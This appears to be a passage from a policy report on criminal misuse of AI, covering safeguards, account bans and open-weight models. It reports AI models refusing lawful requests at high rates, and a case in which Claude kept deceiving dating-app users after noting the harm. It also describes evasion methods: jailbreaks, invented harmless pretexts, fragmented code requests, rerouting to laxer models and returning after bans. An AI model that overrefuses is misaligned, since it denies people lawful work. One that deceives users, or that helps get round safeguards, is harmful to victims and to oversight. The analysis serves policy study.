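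The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the range of topics. An AI model picked out the other 2,603, which seemed to be about programming or hacking with AI's help. The researchers acknowledge that their sample therefore heavily overrepresented AI-assisted programming. But this bias works against their main finding that criminals had little success with these tools, because evidence of success was most likely to appear in the AI-selected threads.

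Forum members were very interested in underground "dark AI" services and often asked for free access to them. Hardly anyone described using one to commit a crime or learn a skill, and some complained that the services couldn't write working code without expert help. People who said they had developed one of the best-known services withdrew it from sale and admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Hughes and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who in 2023 examined 212 services selling jailbroken models and traced them to only eight underlying services.

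Most members who used AI chose mainstream products. Those who benefited most already had some skill. A programmer could use AI to look up error messages faster, but someone who couldn't read code didn't know what to ask for or which part had broken. Many of the success stories were about lawful jobs and hobbies.

Beginners in cybercrime often had less need for AI because they could already get ready-made scripts from forums. If ChatGPT refused to write malicious code for them, they could use a tool that predated it, so the refusal may have prevented very little harm even if they never found a way around it.

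AI made more difference to schemes that were already heavily automated and earned little from each attempt, such as spam websites, mass-produced e-books, social media bots and some romance scams. Even these took a lot of human work. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people were talking to companion chatbots instead.

Jailbreaks became harder to find. Early in the period, members often got round the safeguards on mainstream models. After late 2024, many complained that working methods were scarce and usually lasted no more than a week. They considered the Chinese model DeepSeek less strict than its American competitors. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable.

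A jailbreak that soon stops working is a bigger problem for a criminal business than for someone with a single question. If each jailbreak takes an evening to find and works for a week, a scammer who needs forbidden answers all year spends about fifty evenings finding them, while the person with one question spends one.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse significantly harder for novices but can't stop a motivated attacker. Their paper is otherwise sceptical of the AI industry, so they had no obvious reason to overstate how well its safeguards work.

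They also propose using prices to measure friction. In 2023 one forum member was selling AI-made nude pictures of any woman a customer chose, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. People who can easily make such pictures themselves have no reason to pay for them, so changes in the price could show how well safeguards are working. By that measure, safeguards have become less effective, because most of the nudification sites that Mantzarlis tested in December 2026 made a nude picture for free. But those sites may give away a few pictures to sell more, and running AI models has become much cheaper since 2023, so the comparison is rough.

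Forum posts are also an imperfect record of crime. Members boast, speculate and repeat news stories, and the researchers did not try to establish whether anyone had committed an offence. The study excludes invitation-only groups and was not designed to cover organised crime or states. Some open discussion may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Criminals who found a profitable use for AI would have good reason not to post about it.

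Hughes and colleagues answer that earlier innovations in cybercrime soon produced a market in tools and guides, and that they would have expected one here if AI had been transforming the business. This argument is reasonable for methods that criminals can sell to each other, but less convincing for methods that are more profitable to use than to sell. The study also can't show how many people gave up on a crime because a chatbot refused to help, which would be the best measure of what safeguards achieve.

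### Signs in 2026 that the barriers are falling

Reports from 2026 describe more capable criminals. Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against hackers, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Google also sells security services. Anthropic has mixed interests, since a report on misuse advertises its vigilance but also shows what criminals managed to do with its product.

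According to Axios, open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading hosted models by July, underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, and hackers had become more comfortable using AI in their usual methods. The security firm Sygnia described a lone hacker who used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks.

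Another security firm, Sysdig, investigated a ransomware attack it called JadePuffer. The firm said a single hacker had used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for most of the work, including writing the attack code and negotiating with the victim. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same.

Walton noticed that the AI in this case may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack left the victim's data unrecoverable. A criminal who can't collect the ransom or restore the data is bad at running ransomware attacks, but the victim still loses the data, so an incompetent attack can do as much damage as a professional one.

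In February, Google reported that financially motivated hackers had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools, but in the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had planned a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computer systems. Based on the style of their code, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. Google warned the software's maker, which may have prevented the attack.

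By September, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, was saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). CyberInsider reports a case from the group's research that month in which a financially motivated attacker built and launched a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours. The group titled its November edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

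Anthropic goes further and says that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The hacktivist with the stolen keys, who seems to have worked alone, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

### Do the forums and the 2026 reports conflict?

The two bodies of evidence mostly describe different people. Hughes and colleagues studied everyday conversation on forums that anyone can join. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical of misuse. A few attackers can do a great deal with AI while most forum members gain little from it. Hultquist's remark is also compatible with the forum study, because even trivial uses count as using AI "in some capacity".

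The sources also agree that AI lets people who already have some skill do much more. One of Anthropic's cases involved a Chinese-speaking hacking group that included two undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company. AI agents let the group keep looking for software flaws while its members were away. This made the group much more productive, but it doesn't show that a person with no training could have done the same.

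Some of the difference is due to timing. Models improved quickly in 2026, so complaints from 2024 and 2025 that chatbots couldn't write working code are a poor guide to what a beginner can do now. The study's finding that novices gain little from AI is probably its most outdated.

Timing doesn't explain everything, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) came out well within the period that the forum study covers, and it reported that criminals with few technical skills were already using AI to develop ransomware. The man convicted in Tokyo in 2024 had done something similar. Such cases can be real but rare. Anthropic can see what users ask for, but often not what they could have done without help. The forum researchers can see only what people choose to post, so neither can measure how many novices have become capable criminals because of AI.

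### Which requests safeguards stop

Anthropic's 2026 report contains some evidence that safeguards still hold back skilled and persistent people. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

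Zhipu is a company, not a criminal gang, but it had more money and expertise than most gangs. Its experience suggests that a strict safeguard can work on the model that has it, and that users will look for a laxer model. If a law had required similar safeguards from every leading provider, Zhipu would have had fewer alternatives.

Another case involved a researcher working on bird flu viruses in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic doesn't allege that he meant any harm, but the work could have made a dangerous virus spread more easily. Anthropic's filters blocked such requests on the stronger models, so he spent weeks using two of the weakest, which gave him mostly clerical help. In the substitution model described earlier, leaving a user with a much worse tool reduces harm by lowering *q*, the quality of the substitute.

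In the cases it describes, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its even more restricted Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 came out partway through the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

Safeguards were much less effective against the dating-app network. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. It stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed that the apps were charging people to talk to matches they believed were human. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued the conversation.

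Some hackers also make their requests look innocent. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that some users had got past refusals by inventing a harmless reason for their request, for example by posing as students. Google's February edition describes a malicious program that requested short pieces of code from Gemini, none of which would have looked suspicious to someone who didn't know what the program was for.

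A partial refusal can still limit the damage. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused to name anyone, and he continued the propaganda by attributing the story to anonymous sources instead.

Refusals therefore seem most useful when the request itself shows the harm, as with a fake nude or a more dangerous virus, and least useful for fraud.

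Estimating how many crimes safeguards prevent is much harder. Britain's AI Security Institute points out that fraudsters hide what they do, and that reports of AI-assisted fraud don't always specify which model they used or how well its safeguards worked. Its tests simulate offenders of different abilities carrying out romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives over many steps. Tests like these can measure how much a model helps each kind of offender, but not how many real offenders would give up without that help.

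### What closing an account achieves

Providers close accounts when they detect misuse, but determined users often come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, including some who were working on a dangerous virus. He was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through new subscriptions under fresh identities. He had also changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

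Google has found hackers preparing for account bans. The May edition of its report describes tools that automatically open large numbers of accounts, and others that combine accounts from several AI companies so that losing one has little effect. The hackers in these examples had links to China, but the tools are publicly available, so ordinary criminals can use them too. OpenAI's 2025 report on scam networks found that scammers very often try to start again after their accounts are closed.

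These examples probably make closures look less effective than they are, because companies can write about banned users they see return, but someone who gives up after one ban leaves them nothing to report. None of these reports gives the share of banned users who come back, which would be the most useful figure for judging closures. A company would have trouble calculating it, because it can't always recognise a returning user or find out whether a missing one has moved to a competitor.

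How much closing an account hinders a criminal depends on how quickly the provider finds him and how quickly he gets another account. For example, suppose a scammer uses each account for 30 days before the provider closes it, then needs three days to replace it. He has a working account 91% of the time. If the provider closes each account after three days instead, that falls to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if the provider still took 30 days to close each account but he had to wait 30 days for a new one. But if he always keeps a spare account ready, he loses almost no time however quickly the provider acts.

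Quick crimes are harder for AI providers to interrupt. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's report took two or three hours, so a provider that notices the next morning is too late to protect the victim, though it may protect the next one. A romance scam usually takes weeks of conversation, which gives the provider more time to step in before the victim loses money.

Verified access and identity checks can make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic can now require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But one financially motivated group in its report had developed ways to get through identity checks on other online services, and someone using a stolen key may avoid the check because the key's owner has already passed it. Checks also burden honest users who can't or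 don't want to provide documents.

Closing accounts works better when companies share what they find. The dating-app network used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic closed the network's accounts and also gave details to the other AI companies, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. If Anthropic had only closed the accounts, the network could have replaced Claude and kept everything else, but after the sharing it would have needed new apps as well as a new chatbot.

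### What investigators can learn from a hosted model

A criminal group's requests to a hosted model can reveal how the group is organised. Anthropic learned from the dating-app studio's use of Claude that about three-quarters of the profiles were artificial, that the studio paid real people to make video calls when users became suspicious, and that it had designed the apps to hide their payment systems from app-store reviewers. A victim who complained to the police would have known almost none of this.

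AI providers sometimes see a scheme before it reaches the public. Social media companies usually discover a propaganda campaign after its posts appear, but its organisers may have used an AI model much earlier to plan it and create fake supporters. Anthropic says it disrupted several such campaigns before they could build an audience.

Detection depends on the provider having something to inspect. The virus researchers' platform had an arrangement that stopped the AI service from keeping records of conversations. Such arrangements protect the secrets of honest businesses, but this one also hid the platform's activity. Stolen keys make detection harder too, because an investigator who looks up the account finds a real company with an ordinary history. Anthropic also needed outside help in the Central African case, which began with a tip from people investigating the Wagner Group, a Russian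 mercenary organisation.

AI companies cannot see the requests an offender makes after he switches to a downloaded model, but he may still leave clues in his work. According to Axios, some hackers have left their instructions to an AI model inside malicious software, and the code that Google examined in May included a severity rating that an AI had apparently made up. Investigators can find these clues only once they have the software, which may already have done damage by then.

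## Open-weight models and suppliers outside a law's reach

Open-weight models are the hardest case for rules on AI suppliers because copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at only a few thousand dollars of computing.

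Licence terms do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

A rule can still have some effect on the websites that distribute models, chiefly Hugging Face. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these sites can remove a model, which is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Making the product harder to get seems to have worked on buyers of ghost-gun kits too. However, anyone who kept a copy of a removed model can put it online again.

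Many of the leading open-weight developers are also outside the United States, including the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to Lawfare. If an American law stops a developer from publishing a model, a Chinese company can still publish a similar one.

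Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, so most people would have to run it on rented computers, which a law can often reach. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is particularly good at hacking, has 320 billion parameters and would take up 160 gigabytes on the same assumption, which fits in the memory of an expensive workstation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from an AI research group, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. Control over rented computers may therefore delay access to any given level of ability by only about a year.

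### How far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the earliest hosted model that did as well on the same tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this for hacking. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

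The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. It found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of a hosted model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

Later evidence doesn't clearly show the gap closing. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can prepare their models for public ones.

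The House committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But its main example is a Chinese model that matched an American one from five months earlier. The difference between five and six months matters less than what defenders can do in that time.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company. AISI also didn't try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

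In the substitution model described earlier, the lag makes the substitute worse, but free publication makes it cheaper. A six-month lag hardly matters to a romance scammer, but it may matter a great deal to someone trying to break into a system that last year's models couldn't breach.

### Mythos Preview and a five-month head start

A restriction can work as a delay, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Instead, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was to let them repair flaws before the model or a similar one became widely available.

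eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* reports that Anthropic identified more than 23,000 flaws in open-source projects, an estimated 6,200 of them serious. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version that it had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model until Z.ai published the weights. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos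 Preview. By then, defenders had had about five months to prepare.

Suppose defenders need eight months with the model to repair the affected software, and attackers who have it do $10 million of harm in each month before the repairs are complete. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers do $80 million of harm. If defenders get it five months earlier, attackers have only three months, and the harm falls to $30 million. But if defenders wait until attackers have the model to start repairs, the same $80 million of harm happens five months later. These figures are invented, and the example fits hacking better than fraud, because no software update can protect people from romance scams.

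The head start was probably less valuable than five months suggests, because flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and a fix protects people only after they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

Mythos Preview may not have been far ahead of what attackers could already use. eWeek mentions a report that at least one unauthorised group gained access to it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, did about as well on a range of hacking tests. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5, so it could still refuse requests and close accounts.

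*Model Panic*, from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, makes a stronger objection. It says that within weeks, two security firms got comparable results from the same software by running several older, freely available models together. This shows that skilled people could do some of the same work without Mythos Preview. But the firms knew from Anthropic's announcement which programs contained flaws, and an attacker without that information would have had a harder search.

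A delay can also hold back both defenders and attackers. R Street describes how the US Commerce Department shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June over fears about hacking, which left both models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown. Defenders had lost access too, so the delay gave them no head start.

### Six thousand models without guardrails

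In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers had labelled them as free of guardrails, with words such as "uncensored". According to ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), people downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

The count is good evidence that such models are easy to find, but weak evidence of how many different models there are, because many are copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the same site up to early March, found that one producer's 192 original models had led to 1,800 repackaged versions. Publishers also choose the labels themselves, so the count doesn't establish what each model will do.

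Downloads are an even weaker guide to crime. One person can download many models, and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. Some users are security testers who have permission to attack a system and need a model that won't refuse. Criminals would account for 22,000 downloads a month if they made one in a thousand, but only 22 if they made one in a million. ThreatDown's figures don't show which of these hypothetical rates is closer to the truth, and the company sells protection against the threat it describes. Cybercrime forums offer better evidence about use, and until the end of 2025 most forum members who used AI preferred mainstream hosted models.

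### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department reported that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" of powerful open-weight models to justify restricting them. Marginal risks are those that open weights add beyond the risks already posed by hosted models and other tools. The department did not rule out future restrictions, according to the passage quoted in R Street's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and respond as they improved, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

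Some of that capacity now exists, since CAISI can test a new open-weight model within weeks. Open-weight models have also become far more capable. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best hosted models by five to 22 months, depending on the task. No open-weight model could then do what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox, so the 2024 finding is a poor guide to hacking risks today.

There is still little direct evidence that these models add harm. The House committee cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But one case doesn't show how much crime these models add, or whether the attacker would have succeeded with something else.

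Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, suggests that a government that wants to block a release ask whether the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and whether blocking it would reduce the danger or only shift access to another country or website. The second question raises the futility argument. Buytaert strongly supports open weights, but wants governments to ask that question about each model instead of assuming the answer.

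### Mandatory testing of capable models

The dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. US officials accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies, and suggested restricting Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that 179 companies signed a letter against such restrictions, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider.

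Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead, he wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

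Anthropic sells access to hosted models and could gain from rules that make open ones harder to publish. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, have warned that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). In response, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

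An American testing law would bind American developers, but foreign developers only if they wanted American customers or their own governments agreed to enforce it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Testing a model after it is published is too late to stop its spread. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it.

A test also achieves little unless failing it has consequences. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls for a ban on models that fail, and criticises the US government's voluntary review programme for apparently leaving out open weights. MacCarthy compares the objection that only bad actors would then have the models to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. MacCarthy replies that criminals would still need a site like Hugging Face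 to find the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both.

MacCarthy's ban would bind hosting sites, cloud companies and business users, and it would affect criminals only by making the model more trouble to get. A criminal could still get the file from an offshore site and run a model the size of GLM-5.3 on his own workstation, but the extra trouble could discourage some opportunists.

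Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. These controls bind chip companies, but they could slow foreign developers who would ignore an American testing law. Smuggling weakens the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Lawfare notes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls, although it might have narrowed faster without them.

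### Opposition to rules on the model itself

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that governments should supervise access to hosted models and leave model files alone. The files are free, so there are no sales to block, and people around the world already have copies. American law is also poorly suited to restricting them. Putting a foreign company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes. Z.ai is on the list, and its models remain freely available. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

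Stout would rely on the companies that provide access, because they can see new accounts, payments and unusual patterns of requests. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If providers stopped more of this copying, foreign developers might fall further behind. This approach binds companies that host models, most of them American. It can also hinder criminals who use hosted models, but it does nothing about those who already have a model's weights.

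R Street asks whether restricting a model controls the capability or only "who can use it easily and who must seek alternative means", and regards the latter as a failure. But denying criminals a tool works by forcing them to look for alternatives. R Street's objection is more convincing when the alternative is free and nearly as good, as it increasingly is for finding known kinds of software flaw. R Street recommends investment in ways to check models, along with voluntary federal guidelines.

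### Limits on Chinese models in government work

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, a House Select Committee on China report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It discusses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen fear that American businesses will come to depend on cheap Chinese models and find them hard to replace, as happened with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

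Critics of US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

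The proposed limits would bind business users, namely contractors and infrastructure operators. Chinese developers could still publish models, hosting sites could still distribute them, and criminals would be unaffected. This only slightly weakens the case for the proposal, because its main purpose is to protect government and infrastructure from the models they use themselves. A power company that obeys the limits gets whatever protection they offer, even if every criminal ignores them. But it would be a mistake to present the limits as a way to keep hacking tools from criminals.

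Compliance could be difficult even for honest contractors, because anyone can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

### Does restriction move use out of sight?

Gomes comes closer to arguing that restrictions backfire than that they are futile. If governments restrict access without offering supervised alternatives, people will move to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can monitor them. Restriction may then reduce what authorities can see more than it reduces the risk.

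The evidence is mostly indirect. Chip smuggling shows that companies evade controls on hardware. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Those employees were breaking workplace rules, perhaps often to save time, so the survey is weak evidence of how criminals would respond to a law on model weights.

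The argument also works better against restrictions on hosted models than against restrictions on open ones. Someone running an open-weight model at home already has no provider watching him, and if he can't get the next open model, he might turn to a hosted one whose provider can watch him.

Gomes proposes building the controls into hardware. New AI chips would keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in regularly with an oversight body. The controls would bind chip makers first, and through them any developer who needed many new chips, including foreign developers if their governments agreed. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would stay outside the system for years. The system would probably not affect a criminal running a small model on an ordinary computer.

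### Waiting for the first serious attack

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that there is little to gain from fighting for a ban on open-weight models now. Governments rarely act against a threat in advance but react strongly once something has gone wrong, so a ban will probably follow if these models enable a large hack or a small biological attack. The essay concedes that AI could improve so quickly that the first biological attack is very large.

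Another problem with waiting is that a ban adopted after an attack would apply to later models, while the attackers kept the one they had used. This may be tolerable for hacking, since software companies can repair the flaws that hackers exploit. Amodei is more worried about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while building defences against it would take years.

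## What AI restrictions cost law-abiding users

AI restrictions impose four main kinds of cost on people who obey the law:

- Refused requests fall mainly on people whose lawful work resembles a crime, such as security researchers and biologists.
- Identity checks fall on people who want fuller access. If the provider also has to keep records of conversations, every customer loses some privacy.
- Compliance costs fall first on developers and providers, which pass some of them on in higher prices.
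- Forgone benefits can fall on people who have never used an AI model, such as a patient whose medicine arrives later than it could have.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a million people use a hosted model, 100 of them are offenders, and a filter blocks 90% of the offenders and 0.5% of everyone else. The filter blocks 90 offenders and about 5,000 lawful users, so fewer than 2% of the people it blocks are offenders.

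The ratio is so high because the base rate, the share of users who are offenders, is so low. If b is the base rate, t the share of offenders the filter catches and f the share of lawful users it wrongly flags, then

lawful users flagged per offender stopped = f × (1 − b) / (t × b)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Offenders stopped | Lawful users flagged | Lawful users per offender |
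|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 56 |
| Filter catches 99% of offenders | 99 | 5,000 | 51 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 6 |
| Only 10 offenders in the million | 9 | 5,000 | 556 |
| Only one offender in the million | 0.9 on average | 5,000 | 5,556 |

Catching more offenders barely improves the ratio of false accusations to offenders caught, while cutting false accusations by 90% cuts the ratio by 90%. The ratio is worst for rare offences, and the crimes people fear most, such as biological attacks, are among the rarest.

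The ratio doesn't measure how much each lawful user loses. If losing the tool costs each of them $200, the original filter imposes $1 million of costs, or about $11,000 for each offender it stops. A brief delay that costs each lawful user $5 would impose only $25,000, though it would probably stop fewer offenders. If just 30 offenders gave up, the filter would delay 167 lawful users for each offender it stopped, but the cost per offender would be about $830.

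Filters usually judge individual requests, so their errors add up for frequent users. If each request has a 0.5% chance of error, someone who makes 200 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Real errors also cluster, so a security tester may see several a day while a novelist may never see one.

### How often models refuse lawful requests

Measured rates of wrongful refusal vary widely with the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several sets of harmless prompts. On XSTest, an older set of safe questions with alarming wording, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. Test designers choose prompts that are likely to confuse a model, so neither range shows how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

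The same study separates a model's own refusals from blocks by a filter around it. On one hard set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the wrongful refusals, and retraining the model would have done little to reduce those blocks.

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, which researchers use to develop medicines. They wrote 47 tasks in three versions each. One version was about a harmless human protein, another about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third about a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They gave each model every version five times.

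The models refused 20% of the harmless requests overall, with individual rates ranging from zero to 91.5%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused 33% of them, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused every request in the riskiest group, so on this test the stricter model turned away many more legitimate researchers without blocking any more of the riskiest requests.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Some of the models most helpful to researchers answered nearly all of them. But xAI's Grok 4.20 refused all 15 and only 3% of the harmless requests, so a model can refuse the requests it should and still answer nearly all the harmless ones.

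Suppose 10,000 people each ask one question about protein design, and one of them wants a weapon. At Grok's refusal rates, a model would stop that person and wrongly refuse about 300 others. At Opus 4.7's rates, it would wrongly refuse about 7,660. A real attacker might disguise the request, which would raise the number of wrongful refusals per attacker stopped for both models.

Refusals do more damage when a model carries out a long task by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can halt an automated research project. If each of ten steps had an independent 3% chance of refusal, the project would fail 26% of the time. At 20% per step, it would fail 89% of the time.

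When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct blocks and mistakes, but because few users are offenders, most were probably mistakes or borderline cases. If the safeguards triggered in 4% of a million sessions, and 100 of those 40,000 sessions belonged to offenders, the other 39,900 would belong to lawful users. Many of the lawful users affected still got an answer, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

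Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

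Later updates reduced the burden. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten filter cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, Anthropic said in September that programmers using Fable 5.1 could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from its hacking safeguards. Reductions this large suggest that many earlier blocks were avoidable, although Anthropic says refining the filters first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

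### Security researchers

AI restrictions place an unusually large burden on security researchers because they need many of the abilities that criminals want. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often has to write the code that exploits it. Organisations also hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and these testers do much of what a real intruder would do.

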